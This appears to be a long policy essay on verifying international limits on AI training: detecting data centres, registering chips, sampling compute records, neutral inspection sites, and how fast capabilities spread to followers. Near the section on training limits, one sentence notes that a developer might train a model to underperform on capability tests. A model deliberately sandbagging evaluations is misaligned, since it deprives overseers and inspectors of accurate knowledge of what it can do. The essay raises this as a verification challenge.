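Insiders can reveal things that no sensor would pick up, such as what a data centre is for. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money received $83 million between them after the bank agreed to a $415 million settlement. Wasil and colleagues suggest similar rewards for people who report secret AI projects. A site with 37,000 chips needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might talk, while a site with a few hundred needs very few people. A determined government could also stop its workers from contacting anyone abroad.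 Regular in-person interviews might get round this, but the government would have to allow them.

Purchases leave records too. Customs officers can look for chip imports that a region's declared data centres would not need, and banks can report unusually large payments for AI hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that suppliers of other specialised equipment could help, since a data centre contains much more than chips.

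*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China each run their own verification effort, building on their intelligence agencies. It also includes a promise taken from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, that neither side will interfere with the other's national technical means of verification. This would help satellite monitoring most, because each side could treat deliberate concealment as a breach even without learning what was inside the building.

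### Counting chips from the factory onward

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than relying on detecting secret data centres. Such sites may be hard to find, and a developer could train one model across many of them. Chips are also closer to the activity that an agreement would limit, and their supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and depends on lithography machines that only ASML makes. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins each AI processor to its high-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, although Google and Amazon design their own.

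Inspectors could compare the figures from different stages of chip production. An AI processor is of little use without memory and packaging, so if memory makers had shipped far more parts than the declared chips contained, the difference would need an explanation. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that packaging and memory, rather than processors, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. While both remain scarce, a large unexplained surplus should stand out.

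Each chip would get an identity number at the factory, and a chip register would record its type, owner and location, along with every later sale, move or disposal. For chips already in use, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. New chips could also report where they are. A chip would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay before each answer arrived would show the maximum distance between the chip and the server. The chip would sign each answer with a secret digital key, so the trustworthiness of its reports would depend on how well that key was protected.

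No such register exists, but public estimates already trace most chips to a company. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had found owners for 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (counted as H100-equivalents) and attributed another 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. These estimates come from company accounts, not serial numbers. For example, Epoch AI (2026) uses analysts' figures to divide Nvidia's revenue among its largest customers.

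A million H100-equivalents could carry out about 27 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time. One hidden developer is very unlikely to have them all, but a register would have to be far more accurate than the public estimates. An error of 1 per cent of the world's stock is about 200,000 chips, enough for five runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more than 500 of 10²⁴.

Chips sold before the register began would be the hardest to account for. Each party would declare its own, and the others would have to rely on satellites and informants to find any it had left out. Delay would make this harder. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so a register that started at the end of that year would have had about three times as much to trace as one that started at the beginning.

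Even the Chinese government may not know where all the smuggled chips are, so it could declare too few without meaning to cheat. The United States would find it hard to tell an honest mistake from cheating. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its compute without better information on who the customers are. Its author hopes the American government secretly keeps a credible estimate of China's total compute.

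China's own chips would not appear in any register that relied on TSMC and the three memory makers. Huawei's output is still small, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese factories, which they could locate because a plant that makes advanced chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret. Whether the Chinese government would let them in is a political question, and it would surely ask for the same access to TSMC's plants.

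### Training spread over many sites

A developer might train a model across many smaller sites instead of one large one. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that train a model together over the internet.

Linked data centres are not much harder to detect than single ones. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. The sites would average more than 800 megawatts each, about eighty times the smallest size that satellites reliably detect. Companies would spread out to find enough electricity, and Epoch AI expects them to build single sites of several gigawatts first.

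Training runs over the internet use much smaller sites, but they also use far less compute than frontier runs. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train leading models such as Grok 4. The compute used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years.

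*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a model with 72 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections and describes the run as substantially larger than any earlier one of its kind. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1/200 of 10²⁶. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes a model with 8.6 billion parameters that 330 participating machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. That run took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP.

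Slow connections are the main technical obstacle to training over the internet. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates, and Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 over home internet lines would take 5,000 years with the simplest method. Newer methods exchange much less data but produce a somewhat worse model. Going from one group of machines to eight reduces quality about as much as losing a third of the compute, and the loss grows with the number of groups. Epoch AI still thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is probably feasible.

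Epoch AI doubts that volunteers could gather enough chips for a frontier training run. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, simulated proteins and at its peak could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The Bitcoin network is a more optimistic comparison. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion, which could have bought enough AI chips for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that training runs over the internet are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

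That forecast is about communities and small companies. A government that broke a treaty could buy its own chips and would accept some inefficiency in return for secrecy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that attempts to break a ban would probably be covert and spread out, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centres. This possibility is a serious objection to relying on satellites.

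Spreading a training run out is much less effective against chip accounting, because it increases the number of chips needed. *Agora* reports 63 per cent of the efficiency of a comparable centralised run, and at that rate 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take about 59,000 H100s instead of 37,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that records of each chip's custody, along with whistleblowers, could still work if a developer used many small clusters. To avoid detection, the developer would have to obtain all those chips without leaving a gap in the records.

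Chip registers would, however, cover only specialised AI chips, not the graphics cards in gaming computers, which did most of the computing in *Agora*. For now those cards add little computing power, since 22 H100s at 35 per cent utilisation could have trained the same model in the same 40 days. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is nearly 4,000 times the size of that run, but a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is only about 40 times its size. At 20-fold growth a year, runs on gaming computers could pass the lower limit within about 15 months.

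## Checking what a known data centre is used for

The same chips can train a forbidden model, serve paying customers or analyse satellite pictures for an army, and the building looks the same from outside. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that spying and hacking are unlikely to give a state reliable knowledge of everything a rival's data centres compute, so the rival would have to help prove its own compliance.

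A state can easily show that it has trained a model. Showing that it has not trained another one is much harder, but it can show what its chips were doing instead. Each chip can run for only a limited number of hours a year, so if permitted work accounts for nearly all of those hours, too few remain for a large forbidden training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this method compute accounting.

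### One run, step by step

Suppose an agreement requires developers to declare any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Before starting, the developer writes a training plan containing the data, the code and the settings, including the model's starting parameters. Harack and colleagues define a complete plan as one from which someone else could reproduce the model almost exactly. If the plan left out the starting parameters, a developer could train a model in secret and declare only the last part of the training.

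The plan contains some of the developer's most valuable secrets, so the developer keeps it private and publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters computed from the plan. The string does not reveal the plan's contents, but anyone who later sees the plan can recompute it and confirm that the plan has not changed.

During the run, the data centre saves snapshots of the model's parameters at regular intervals and publishes a commitment to each one. These snapshots, together with the data and settings, form a training transcript. The site's owner keeps similar records of everything else the chips do.

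Inspectors then choose stretches of the work at random. For a stretch of training, they load the snapshot saved at its start, repeat the calculation with the declared data and compare the result with the next snapshot. The match is only approximate, because AI chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation. The inspectors work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak information.

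A fairly small sample is enough to catch a large violation. At 35 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 80 million hours on H100 chips, or 4.6 per cent of the hours that a site with 200,000 of them has in a year. To hide the run there, the owner would have to falsify the records for about that share of the site's work. If inspectors check n equal stretches, the chance that at least one of them is false is:

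1 − (1 − 0.046)ⁿ

Sixty-four checks give a 95 per cent chance. Smaller runs take many more.

| Hidden run (FLOP) | Share of the site's year | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 4.6% | 64 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.46% | about 650 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.046% | about 6,500 |

These numbers are based on the assumption that repeating the work always exposes a false record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a cheat might be able to fake records of training that never took place. It lists developing tests for code and data built to fool inspectors as one of the unsolved research problems.

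An owner could also record the work truthfully but lie about how long it took. If the site ran at 40 per cent utilisation but its owner reported 35, the spare capacity over a year would be about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the size of the run in the first row. Inspectors would therefore need to know how fast the declared work should go. Power meters would help, because a site doing extra work uses more electricity than its declared work needs. But nobody can yet predict the best achievable speed and power use of an arbitrary AI workload accurately enough.

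If the records are inconsistent, the inspectors need a way to challenge the owner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests they first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks on a narrow part of the work. If doubts remain, they could demand a temporary shutdown of the cluster or impose a partial penalty.

Harack and colleagues would let human assessors examine the secret files as a last resort and report only a yes or no on each question. An assessor's memory cannot be wiped like a computer's, so assessors might have to agree not to work for any government or leading AI company for some years. In an extreme case they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues think would rarely be workable. As a milder precedent, Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms.

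All this has to happen quickly. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a system gives the other side no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. The 84-day run priced earlier would leave inspectors less than three months to sample the records, raise a challenge and get an answer.

They would also have to work out whether a company had cheated alone or with its government's help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations, since they should notice them before foreign inspectors do. If a government failed to report a violation, other governments could suspect it of complicity.

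### Six kinds of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It divides verification into four questions: whether the declarations are true, whether the declared work obeys the rules, whether known data centres are used for anything undeclared, and whether there are hidden data centres. The system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat would look for the question that inspectors were worst at answering.

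The paper proposes six "layers" of verification, each of which should eventually be able to answer all four questions without the others.

| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of what they compute | Hackers can probably defeat current features |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned networking hardware |
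| Analog sensors | Meters compare power use or heat with the declared work | The methods are unfinished and imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A few loyal accomplices may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Staff contradict one another or the records | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

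The three layers that rely on people are closest to ready. They need little new technology, and many people have worked on frontier models. The published contributor lists have 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. However, a violator could use a smaller, carefully vetted team, and the number of people it needs will fall as AI systems take over more of the research.

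The chip layer would give the clearest view of what a chip computes, but its security is weak. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. A hardware flaw usually lasts for the life of the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and the world's stock of AI chips is now several times larger.

Taps and sensors avoid that expense because inspectors could add many of them to existing chips. One device per chip would mean making and installing millions. One per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise, and the utilisation example above shows how much an error of a few percentage points could hide.

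*Verifying International Agreements on AI* found plausible answers to every method of evasion it considered, but it expects the technical layers to remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress. Funding for this research was small when the paper appeared. Grants for one family of devices came to $4.1 million in 2024, and funders announced a further $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025. Together these come to at most $14.1 million, about two and a half hours of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026.

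The six layers may also be less independent than they look. If each had a separate 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. But a small, loyal team could defeat all three human layers, and a flaw in the trusted equipment might affect several of the technical ones. If the three human layers always failed together, and the three technical layers always failed together, the chance of missing the violation would be 25 per cent.

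### A data centre under joint control

Harack and colleagues assume conditions that make verification hard: developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and a treaty may have to cover secret military and intelligence work. They conclude that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that states probably could after a few years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons.

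One proposed scheme depends on a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country, which both sides would build, inspect and guard. The developer's own data centre publishes commitments as it works. The developer later sends the real files, encrypted, to the neutral site, where computers confirm that they match the commitments and then run the other side's tests on them. The developer cannot see the test questions, the other side cannot see the model, and only the results leave the building. Both sides read the testing program beforehand so that neither can use it to steal secrets.

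Commitments are useful only if the developer's equipment generates them accurately. Some leading AI chips already have a feature, confidential computing, that runs an agreed program on private data and certifies the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that works on privacy technology. Harack and colleagues think this feature could let verification start quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expresses doubt that present versions would withstand a determined state, which a pilot among willing partners cannot settle.

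Alternatively, new networking hardware could record everything that passes between the chips. Harack and colleagues estimate that developing and installing such devices might take as little as several months of focused work, whereas a new feature inside AI chips would take several years to spread through the world's stock. The estimate of several months looks optimistic, since they also acknowledge many open questions about how costly and difficult these devices would be to use at scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that designing and testing one similar device will take up to two years, before installation.

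Governments that wanted an agreement sooner could accept more intrusive inspections. According to the same study, inspectors with physical access can often make up for missing technology, as with the chip counts and cameras described earlier. The study also describes how they could physically limit training without seeing any code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text for customers but not the updates that chips exchange during a large training run.

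The country hosting the neutral data centre could seize it, along with any secrets inside, and better hardware cannot remove this political risk. Each side would feel safer with the data centre on its own soil, but that would make the other side feel less safe. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical method, could in principle show that a model obeys a rule without revealing anything else about it, but they still need far too much computing to be used on frontier models.

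### Fewer sites, but more secrets in each

Concentration makes several of these tasks easier. Inspectors would have fewer places to visit, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that fewer governments would have to cooperate. Having fewer sites would not change the number of sensors or random checks needed, because the number of sensors depends on the number of chips and the number of random checks depends on the share of all declared work that is false.

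The owner of a large site also has more to protect. Daley describes a cluster used for permitted research, commercial work, intelligence analysis and military work. To check the size of one training run there, an inspector might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how fast the country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. If the military work had its own building, the owner could open the others with less worry. Harack and colleagues therefore advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, ideally before anyone negotiates inspections.

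Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have used this conflict between transparency and security to explain why arms control is so rare. According to summaries of their work by Daley and by Harack and colleagues, a state needs to see enough to trust that its rival is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of access satisfies one side without endangering the other, and in some cases no such level exists.

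Saddam Hussein, for example, obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that they would learn how his security services protected him and that foreign powers would use the information to attack his regime. The conflict between inspection and security disappears if a rival's spies already know everything that inspectors might see by accident, but states can rarely be sure of that.

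Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, look at how two properties of a technology affect the problem. One is how easily an outsider can distinguish its military use from its civilian use, and the other is how far it is integrated into civilian life. Daley reports their comparison of missiles in fixed silos with biotechnology, and places AI data centres between the two, though they don't fit there neatly.

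| Technology | Can outsiders tell what it is for? | Is it part of civilian life? |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | Easily | Hardly at all |
| Biotechnology | With difficulty, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons | Deeply |
| Frontier data centres | The building is easy to recognise, but its work is not | Deeply |

Whether a data centre is closer to the missile case or the biological case depends on what an agreement limits. A limit on the number of large sites would be fairly close to the missile case, because inspectors could check it without learning much about the work inside. A limit on the models that a company may train is closer to the biological case on both properties.

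That comparison is discouraging, because the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international verification system. Daley cautions that disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls also contributed to this. Harack and colleagues add that the great powers were willing to do without verification partly because they doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Governments that expect AI to decide the balance of power would worry more about such violations. They might behave more as states did over the Chemical Weapons Convention, which they agreed only after spending decades solving the problem of verification.

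Unlike a fermenter, a data centre can keep an exact record of its work, and cryptography can show an inspector that the record is genuine without revealing its contents. If methods like the neutral data centre proved secure, transparency and secrecy would conflict less for AI than for biology.

### How better monitoring could make agreement harder

Daley doubts that better technology alone would solve the problem. His test case is an agreement between the United States and China under which any training run above a set amount of compute on covered chips would be illegal unless declared in advance. The agreement would not limit what either country could build, so its only purpose would be to warn each country of the other's large runs.

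He chose a modest bargain but still had to assume that both countries would want it. That assumption is plausible if neither country expects a short lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly. If the leader does expect a monopoly, it has little reason to warn the follower, much as the leader in the earlier bargaining example preferred to race.

Daley describes a loop that could undo the agreement even if both states share an interest in warning. A state worries about what its rival will infer from monitoring data, so it provides less, and the rival becomes less certain that the state is complying. Better analysis reduces that uncertainty but also extracts more secrets from the same data. For example, a series of short compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The rival can also store the data and study them years later with better AI, so the monitored state has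 to plan for the worst case and becomes even more reluctant to share. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state then point to the remaining doubt and demand more access.

The early 1963 negotiations for a nuclear test ban show how a disagreement about uncertainty can block a treaty. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed sending inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that no technical expert had produced either number. Each reflected how much doubt and how much spying a government thought it could accept. This was one of several disagreements, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty that the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

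An AI agreement would raise the same kind of question. In the sampling example, raising the chance of catching a hidden 10²⁶ FLOP run from 95 to 99 per cent would take about 100 checks instead of 64. Governments would have to decide for themselves which chance to accept, because the calculation only gives the number of checks each one requires.

Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which also shows how opponents can exploit a real technical doubt. A state could in theory muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a very large underground cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to build the cavity and hide the work. Critics of AI verification could likewise raise one possible evasion after another, such as splitting a training run among several companies, and treat each as proof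 that verification had failed.

His main remedy is what he calls filterability. A monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it could reveal, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He also wants both sides to agree in advance on how to test evasion methods, with independent experts repeating the tests and publishing how uncertain the results are. The experts could keep the evasion methods secret so that cheats can't learn from them.

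Scientists from different countries could begin this work before diplomats negotiate a treaty. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing ideas that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. That took two decades. Daley considers this far too slow for AI and proposes short rounds of testing that the experts could revise as the technology changed.

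Daley acknowledges that these proposals have limits. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could resist a hostile state. Rules for inspectors also cannot control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. Daley expects his measures to slow the loop but not stop it.

The loop is a plausible mechanism, but Daley does not measure how strong it would be. A neutral data centre that released only a yes or no would leave a rival little to analyse. Results at fixed intervals would also reveal less about a laboratory's schedule than a report after each run, although the duty to declare runs in advance would still reveal much of it. The 1963 case is also partly encouraging, because the two governments banned the tests they could verify without inspectors and left the rest for later. An AI agreement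 could likewise start with the limits that are easiest to check, in line with the small steps Oye suggested.

### What a limit on training may miss

A compute threshold is a poor guide to danger if a model can gain important abilities without a larger training run. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) raised this objection to the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and to a similar American rule at 10²⁶, which President Trump had just revoked. Both rules were based on the idea that new capabilities came mainly from larger pre-training runs, but companies were by then also building "reasoning" models, which calculate for longer before they answer.

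Caputo suspected that pre-training was reaching its limits, partly because good training text was running out. The evidence since then is mixed. Training compute has kept growing, but more of the improvement has come from post-training and inference. The objection holds even if pre-training continues to grow, because a developer could use these other methods to give a model that falls below the threshold the abilities that lawmakers associated with models above it.

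Reinforcement learning is the easier part to fix because it changes a model's parameters, so an agreement can count it as training. The European law already refers to the cumulative compute used for training, although Caputo thought that regulators would have to interpret those words quite broadly to capture what reasoning models add. The rule of thumb based on parameters and tokens leaves out most of this compute, so inspectors would have to add up the chip-hours, including those used to generate practice answers. They would also need to link each round of training to earlier ones, or a developer could divide a large run into several small ones.

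Inference is harder to cover than training. A model that thinks for longer keeps the same parameters, so no definition of training would include the extra computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could instead require developers to account for all large-scale computing, including inference. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the declared questions on the declared model and check that the answers match those recorded. This requires a way to reproduce answers reliably and a secure store of users' questions, many of which are private.

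That reply works for inference on thousands of chips over several months. But a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, and the paper concedes that a frontier model might be dangerous without mass use. So little computing could fall within a power meter's margin of error. Chip features and network taps might still detect it, if researchers can make them secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes preventing a model's parameters from leaving a closely monitored data centre, so that nobody could run a copy elsewhere.

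Physically limiting connection speeds between groups of chips would help least here, because it is meant to block training while still allowing inference. It might also hinder reinforcement learning less than pre-training, since separate groups of chips can generate practice answers with little communication.

Daley accepts that training compute will not always be a good measure but defends it for the near future. A large training run needs many chips, a lot of power and close coordination, and it can produce evidence before the model is finished. He would therefore treat a threshold as a warning signal and change what inspectors monitor as the technology changes. This is a good argument for a duty to declare large runs, but a weaker argument for a treaty meant to keep a particular capability out of reach.

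Testing the models themselves would measure capability more directly. Inspectors could run tests regularly and give each model plenty of inference time, so that the results included what it could do with the extra computation. But the science of such tests is still at an early stage, and a developer might train a model to underperform on them.

Extending the rules to inference would also make monitoring much more intrusive. Most of the newly covered chips would be serving ordinary customers, so governments would have to persuade the public as well as each other that inspectors could not read private conversations.

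## How capabilities spread to actors who could not afford them first

Small training runs are much harder for inspectors to detect than large ones, and the run needed to reach any given capability gets smaller each year. The number of actors an agreement has to cover therefore depends on which capability it concerns. Very few companies can reach the frontier, which keeps advancing and getting more expensive. Many more will be able to reach today's frontier in a few years, once the price has fallen, and some will do so without paying even the lower price.

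### Two effects of cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of falling costs. In their model, developers buy compute and turn it into performance. Better chips provide more operations per dollar, and better algorithms provide more performance per operation. Either improvement has an access effect, because a given level of performance costs less and more developers can afford it. It also has a performance effect, because each developer gets more performance for the same money.

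Falling training costs can greatly widen access to a capability. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers with fixed budgets: a large investor, a company that spends moderately and an individual. All three eventually reach each new capability, but the large investor always gets there first, followed by the company and then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large investor is far beyond it.

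Leading developers increase their spending faster than anyone else and keep some of their best methods to themselves, so their lead can grow. The lead shrinks if extra performance stops being useful. By the early 2000s, for example, computers could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy, and a richer developer gains little by improving on that. Some dangerous capabilities may have a similar ceiling. If a model already gave complete and correct help with a particular weapon, a better model would add little, and developers further behind would eventually build models that helped about as much.

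### How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

A simple formula puts numbers on the access effect, if progress is steady:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ (a × h)ᵗ

C₀ is what a run costs today, and C(t) is the cost of reaching the same capability t years later. Algorithmic progress, a, is the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed each year. The factor h is the yearly improvement in what a dollar buys in chips, which Epoch AI puts at 1.49. A run that costs $1 billion today would then become cheaper as follows:

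| Assumption | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| a = 3, chips improve | $50 million | $11 million |
| a = 6, chips improve | $12.5 million | $1.4 million |
| a = 3, no better chips | $111 million | $37 million |

The last row describes a developer that can still use everyone else's algorithms but can't get any new chips because of export controls. It would need about four years, instead of three, to bring the cost down to $11 million, so even a perfectly enforced chip ban would delay it by only about a year.

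The same numbers also show the performance effect. In the first row, the cost falls 89-fold in three years, so a leader still spending $1 billion would then get what $89 billion buys today. Leaders have also been spending more each year.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

Analysts can look up chip prices, but they have to infer *a* from models whose developers often keep the details secret. Published estimates range from about 3 to about 60. At *a* = 60, the $1 billion run would cost $11 million after one year and about $125,000 after two, which almost any company could afford.

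One of the lower estimates comes from *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024), which used a study of language models in which the compute needed halved every 8.4 months. That makes *a* about 2.7, and the study's 95 per cent interval is 1.9 to 4.8. Mertens and colleagues found a factor of 7.5 in about two years, which also comes to about 2.7 a year.

Estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls depend heavily on which models analysts compare. Epoch AI publishes training compute for many models, along with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests. DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 with about a sixth of the compute. That implies that the compute needed for a given score fell at least 2.8-fold a year. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released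 in January 2026, less than seven months after xAI's Grok 4, scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall more than 3,000-fold a year.

The second figure is not a reliable rate of progress. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI may have used far more compute than it needed. But the comparison shows how analysts can get a very high number by looking for the cheapest model that matches an older one. That number also includes any savings from training on a stronger model's answers, which makes a developer's own run cheaper because someone else has already paid for a more expensive one.

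For an agreement, who can make these savings matters more than whether they count as algorithmic progress. A government estimating when other states could train a given model should include every saving available to them, but it should use a lower figure when asking what would happen if the leading developers stopped publishing and selling access.

### A forecast from 2024

In March 2024, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, used these trends to predict that the cost of reaching any given capability would fall roughly 1,000-fold in five years. His rates give about 740-fold. He expected a few companies to dominate the frontier while older capabilities spread quickly.

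Scharre estimated that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in 2022 and that a developer could match it for $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. At the end of 2024, DeepSeek trained V3, a clearly better model than GPT-4, for under $6 million, so the 2024 estimate was about right, or even slightly too high.

He also considered developers that could buy no chips better than those of 2020. The same training run would cost them about four times as much as it cost the leaders in 2024 and ten times as much in 2027, so they would soon be unable to afford frontier runs. They could still reach capabilities two to three years behind the frontier. At his rates, better algorithms halve the compute needed every 8.4 months, which makes up for a tenfold difference in cost after about 28 months.

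However, some of Scharre's dollar figures for these developers are too low. In his example, better algorithms alone cut their cost for a training run from $120 billion in 2028 to $600 million by 2032. At the rate of algorithmic progress he assumes, the cost would fall only to about $2.3 billion. The $600 million figure is correct only if the developers' chips also improve, which his scenario rules out.

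### How far behind the followers are

By 2026 the measured lags were much shorter than two to three years. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to outscore the older leader rather than just come statistically close.

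The gap averaged 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. That is closer to the six-month figure than to the four-month one.

Even six months may underestimate how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers focus more on improving public scores. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, and the index leaves those out.

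The lag for Chinese models was longer. Epoch AI found that they had trailed American models by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. That figure covers both closed and open-weight Chinese models, and the data end in December 2025.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured only skill at cyberattacks. It reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Open-weight models released during most of 2025 had trailed closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

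| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models and the frontier, many tests | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| Chinese and American models, many tests | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyberattacks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Stanford University's *AI Index* went further and called the gap between the two countries "effectively closed". According to Business Today (2026), it found that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. That figure compares scores on one date, and a model with a slightly higher score can still be months ahead. Stanford also reported that the two countries had traded the lead several times, whereas American models led throughout on Epoch AI's index, so even which country is ahead depends on the measure.

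The difference in ability can also be large even when the lag is short. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model available when GLM-5.2 came out scored 60.

When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, it was catching up faster on the simulated network attack than on the hardest exploits. In the exploit tests, models tried to use 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Yet Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, which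 only four closed models had managed in earlier tests.

Scharre's forecast of a two-to-three-year lag applied to developers with no access to newer chips. Chinese companies smuggled and rented such chips, and for a time could buy versions Nvidia had designed for them, so the shorter lags do not refute his forecast. But access to chips does not seem to fully explain why the lags were shorter.

### Closer than their budgets suggest

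A rough calculation shows what lag to expect from spending alone. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms multiply its effect by a, the frontier advances by a factor of 5a a year. A developer whose budget grows at the same pace, but which always has only 1/R of the leader's compute, would trail by:

lag in years = log R ÷ log (5a)

Z.ai spent $216 million on research and development compute in the year to mid-2025, and OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, so R, the ratio of their spending, is about 23. The expected lag is 14 months with a = 3 and 11 months with a = 6. It drops below seven months, the upper end of what AISI measured for Z.ai's model, only at a = 60.

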